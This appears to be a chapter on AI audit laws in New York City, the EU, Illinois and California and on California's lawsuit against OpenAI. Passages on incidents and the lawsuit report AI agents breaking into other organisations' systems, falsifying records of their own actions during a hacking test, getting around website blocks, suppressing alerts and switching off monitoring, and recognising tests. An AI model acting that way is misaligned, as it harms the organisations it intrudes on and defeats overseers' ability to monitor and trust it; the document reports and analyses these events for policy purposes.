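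Auditors can report their uncertainty without waiting for better science. METR did this when it published all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained why it trusted none of them. Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish a measure of evaluation awareness alongside every safety result, so readers can judge how far to trust a good result.

A careful auditor would list the tools available to the agent with 300 clean runs and report that it never tried to break out. The auditor would put the rate of attempts below about 1% in similar runs, but warn that the agent had apparently recognised 240 of the 300 runs as tests and that nobody had tested it alongside other agents. These tests can't justify a simple pass, though a manager deciding whether to release the model would probably prefer one.

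## Laws that require audits, and what follows a bad result

As of December 2026, only a few laws require audits of AI systems, and most of them let the company decide what to do about a bad result. New York City has enforced its law on hiring software for more than three years, long enough to show how such a law works in practice.

### A law that employers could opt out of

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, calculating impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

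The law sets no pass mark. If the application-scoring software gave women an impact ratio of 0.5, the employer could publish that number and keep using the software. A rejected woman could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the published ratio would help her case. An employer that ignores the law can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

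For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look up 391 employers online as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it may not have covered many of them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose a recruiter reads every application and treats the software's score as one consideration among five. The employer can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

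Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that equally, or employers with worse results may not have published them. An employer sees its result before it publishes anything, and a bad ratio gives it good reason to ask its lawyers whether the law covers it.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool and that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

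The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, which sent 75% of them to the wrong place.

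Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work because many applicants don't know that software has scored them. The city could have required every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and explain any exemption it claims, which would have given its inspectors a list to check.

### Europe's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The rule applies to those that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor examines how the company has carried out its legal duties, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements and assessing the risks its service creates for society. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

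In Europe, a platform with a less than positive audit report has a month to say in writing how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must later publish both the report and its reply, with confidential parts removed. New York employers, by contrast, publish only a few ratios. The first European reports appeared in late 2024.

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) uses these audits as a precedent for AI. Platforms, like AI, are sensitive technology, and few people knew how to audit them when the law took effect, but the EU didn't wait for the auditing profession to mature.

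It is harder to show that the audits changed how platforms behave. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue ticks misled users about who had been verified and its advertising archive was inadequate. The Commission had opened the investigation into X in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit, so an audit can't have prompted it. The Commission can investigate a platform even if its audit was positive, and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A platform therefore has more reason to take its auditor's warnings seriously than a New York employer facing a $500 fine does.

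### Illinois requires audits from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, is the first American law to require audits of frontier developers. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further than the otherwise similar laws in California and New York.

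The audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that first meets these criteria later has 90 days to hire one. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety.

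Latham & Watkins expects these conditions to rule out many candidate auditors at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Financial auditors may not know enough about AI, and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit or may be too close to the developers.

The act requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the danger. A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must also cover models that the developer uses only internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has published what the law requires and kept to its framework.

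The law requires a framework to cover certain subjects, but the developer sets its own thresholds. One company might promise to stop using a model in-house once it can carry out a cyberattack unaided, while another might promise only to hold a meeting. Both could pass the audit if they kept their promises. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety, which might reveal some of the difference between the two.

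The required audit covers the act's section on frameworks and public reports. The deadline for reporting incidents to the state is in a separate section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer met it. This gap is strange, given that OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

### Duties, promises and registers

Several other measures that politicians describe as AI audit laws don't require developers to get an audit. The table lists what each one requires.

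| Measure | Kind of measure | What it demands | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to have an audit | Large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year | January 2028 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Duty to disclose | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty to disclose, and a register of developers | Much the same as California's, plus registration every two years | January 2027 |
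| California's SB 813 | Standards for auditors | A state agency brings people together to write them | Signed September 2026 |
| California's AB 1405 | Register of auditors | Auditors register before they offer or conduct AI audits | Signed September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Duty to test | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce serious risks | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
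| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signatories bring in outside auditors or evaluators | Signed September 2026 |

The California and New York disclosure laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But Latham & Watkins point out that each company writes this policy itself, and no rule requires it to have an audit.

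California's two newer laws deal with the supply of auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups, which will set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would do the checking. AB 1405 creates the register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. If the state interprets "audit" broadly, university researchers might have to register before testing hiring software or conducting a study like *Gender Shades*.

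Neither law requires developers to hire a registered auditor, so California could end up with careful standards and a list of approved firms that have very few clients. The governor's expert group might change this. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the group was due to recommend in November whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to admit embedded evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Virginia has moved more slowly. Its legislature told a commission to study how to license verification organizations, and could consider a bill in early 2027.

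One argument for setting standards before requiring audits is that if Illinois developers had needed an audit in 2026, they would have had to choose from a few dozen evaluation organizations with no agreed method. But people may put little effort into developing a standard that nobody has to use, and Illinois has given auditors a date by which they will have paying clients.

### The European code's escape clause

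The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't require an outsider to do the testing. The drafters of a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, had to decide whether to ask for that.

Soder and Oueslati called outside assessment probably the most contentious measure in the drafting. In March 2025, they wrote that it should be the default, with an exemption only for a developer that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. They argued that EU law already requires independent checks on syringes and boilers. They also thought outside checks would help small European companies. A carmaker is usually big enough to demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on an American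 company's model has to accept the model as offered or go without it.

The final code was fairly close to their proposal. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale harm. They can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one already evaluated this way, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. As an example of an adequate search, the code gives a public call lasting 20 business days, the same four weeks as in the proposal.

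A developer that didn't want outside evaluators could try to use these exceptions by setting terms that no good evaluator would accept. It would still have to tell the EU's AI Office what it had done, and the office could ask questions. A company can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements. The code puts pressure on developers to use outside evaluators but doesn't quite require it.

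Hiring software comes under a different part of the AI Act, on high-risk systems. Those rules had not taken effect by December 2026. When they do, the developers of most such software will be able to assess it without an outside auditor.

### What the White House accord has produced

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, which had required developers to share safety test results with the government. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of new frontier models. PPC Land (2026) describes this as "a full circle, completed in 17 months". The accord of 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, was also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

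According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the one-page accord calls for each signatory to set up internal controls and a safety team, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee check that the company fixes its problems. The federal government cannot enforce any of these requirements, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

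Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by inviting a sceptical research group to examine its training, or by paying the consultants who designed its controls to approve them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the gap she describes is real.

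The signatories met administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the companies agreed to some dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same day, each will announce how it plans to introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
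- By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls will be in place.
- By then each will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review whether it has kept to the accord.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given outside evaluators access, so the other four companies probably have more to do to meet the first deadline. The dates improve on the original page because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. Companies can meet the deadlines without publishing what the auditor finds.

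### Congress and other governments

The FRONTIER Act would turn some of these promises into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the bill, but it still had no committee vote in September, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was calling for one. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer satisfy parts of the law by complying with a federal rule instead, if the state finds that the rule is at least as strict on incident reports and that it requires equivalent outside audits. The accord would almost certainly not qualify, since it has no enforceable rules on incident reports or audits.

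Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. The statement doesn't oblige companies to do anything. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that medium-sized countries could combine their economic weight with California's to persuade the largest developers to follow the state's guidelines. That might work if those governments agreed to buy only from companies that had passed an evaluation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubted that an international system would make much progress before the United States had a national one.

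O'Shaughnessy also warned that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, by contrast, worried that companies might test for show and thought strong legal requirements could prevent it. Both can be right, because New York City's weak law produced very little auditing, and a stricter one might have produced many adequate but unenthusiastic audits, which would still have been an improvement.

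### A failed audit in Illinois

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before its staff use that model widely. In 2028, the auditor discovers that the developer skipped the test for one internal model.

The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation of this kind and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. If they obtain an unredacted copy, the public can't get it through a freedom of information request.

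Readers would therefore probably learn that the company had broken a promise, which the accord does not guarantee, but they might not learn which model was involved or what it could do.

The act doesn't make the developer stop using the model. The company could even rewrite its framework to remove the promise of the test, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in Illinois only when the company hasn't filed a disclosure statement and paid its fee. The emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

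The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

Europe has gone furthest on this point. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it. If necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A bad report from an outside evaluator wouldn't trigger any of this automatically, but it would give the Commission a reason to investigate.

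### How much a violation costs

Only the Attorney General can seek the Illinois act's larger fines. These depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can face these fines for breaking its own framework, making a misleading statement about it, or not having an audit.

These fines are small for such companies. The audit rule covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine could take at most 0.2% of a developer's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost $1 million or more. A company that skipped its first audit could save about as much as it paid in fines, at least until the second violation.

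The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

The publicity from the Illinois fines may matter more than the money. If a state takes a developer to court over a broken safety promise, customers, insurers and investors will read about it. But publicity works better against a company trying to sell to banks than against one whose customers don't care.

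### Would the summer's breaches have counted?

Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and California gives them 15 days. Under the Illinois act, the period starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened. If someone is in imminent danger, all three states allow only 24 hours.

Illinois legislators passed the act in May 2026, before agents broke into Hugging Face, and its definition fits the later breaches badly. Most of the definition's categories require death, injury or a full catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage.

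The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and has to show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of their own actions during a test meant to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the attack qualified. That argument would be much harder to make about the Medicare portal, where an agent on an ordinary research task got around a website's blocks.

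A developer that did have to report would tell the state. The act doesn't require it to tell the victim, though data breach laws might. A better rule for cases like these would require a developer to warn the owner within days whenever its own model enters someone else's computer system without authorisation.

### Can the people harmed sue?

The Illinois act doesn't let private individuals or companies sue a developer for violating it, but it preserves their rights under other laws. If a developer's AI agent broke into a company's servers in 2028, the company could still sue for negligence and might use the published audit report as evidence that the developer knew its controls were weak.

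Job applicants already sue over hiring software without relying on audit laws. Derek Mobley says that employers using software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. The judge didn't decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated, but the rulings suggest that a vendor can't always escape a lawsuit by saying that the employer made the decision.

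New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, should make claims easier for European victims. The rules treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective system won't have to prove that its maker was careless, and a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The rules cover injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, so they would do little for a job applicant whose only loss was the job.

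Suing is slow everywhere, and the people with the smallest losses can rarely afford it. Victims also have to know what happened to them before they can sue, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins.

### Does passing an audit protect a company?

In Illinois, a clean audit report does not give a developer immunity. A developer sued after an accident could still show jurors the report as evidence that it had been careful, and the report might persuade them.

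California considered a much stronger measure in an early version of SB 813, which would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model. Supporters hoped this protection would persuade companies to accept checks they could otherwise refuse. The risk was that a lenient auditor would certify an unsafe model, leaving the developer with less to fear from an accident and victims to bear the losses. The law that the governor signed in September focuses on standards instead.

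Texas gives companies more limited protection. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, shields a company from liability under that law if the company discovers its own violation by testing. This gives legal teams less reason to avoid tests that might reveal a violation. A certificate that blocks lawsuits, by contrast, gives a company a reason to look for an auditor who will pass it, because the protection depends on passing.

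Signing the EU's code helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act, but it doesn't prevent someone who has been harmed from claiming damages.

### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Both kinds of claim are much older than the AI industry, and Bonta brought them without a failed audit or an applicable audit law.

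Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents, and blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. He also says the company missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers dangerous. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. But California judges can count violations in other ways. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, they counted Johnson & Johnson's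 individual communications, and the company ended up with a penalty of about $302 million.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. The first argument is a weak legal defence, since a company can be negligent in the same way as its competitors, but it does raise a fair question about why California sued only one developer when Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations.

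The public nuisance claim could go either way. Local governments in California brought similar claims against companies that had sold lead paint, which led to a $305 million settlement in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer because it thought the doctrine didn't fit the sale of products. In OpenAI's case, a model it never intended to release caused most of the damage, so the claim isn't mainly about selling a product. That may help California, because running a dangerous test is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory that lets fumes drift over its neighbours.

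The deception claim may be easier to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements about its controls with the company's own records. Such claims also give voluntary promises some legal weight. If a signatory of the White House accord told customers that an independent auditor monitored its models, but the auditor had seen almost nothing, a state might treat the statement as misleading even though the accord isn't enforceable.

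Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure, in early October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites a research report that OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This may lead some other developers' lawyers to advise their clients to publish less. A legal duty to report incidents would weaken that advice, because failing to report would also be penalized.

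Like California, other states are using older laws. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users, such as encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves. The Florida Attorney General also named Sam Altman as a defendant and accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of safety. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

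These suits have some advantages over an audit. A state can demand internal documents and question managers under oath, and OpenAI can't end the state's investigation. Bonta says the true extent of the violations is unknown because the company hasn't been open about them, and a court could order it to produce the records. But a lawsuit starts after the damage and may take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times.

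If California wins, somebody will have to check whether OpenAI obeys the judge's order. American courts sometimes appoint an independent monitor to do this at the company's expense. The monitor would report to the judge, and OpenAI would need the judge's permission to end the arrangement.
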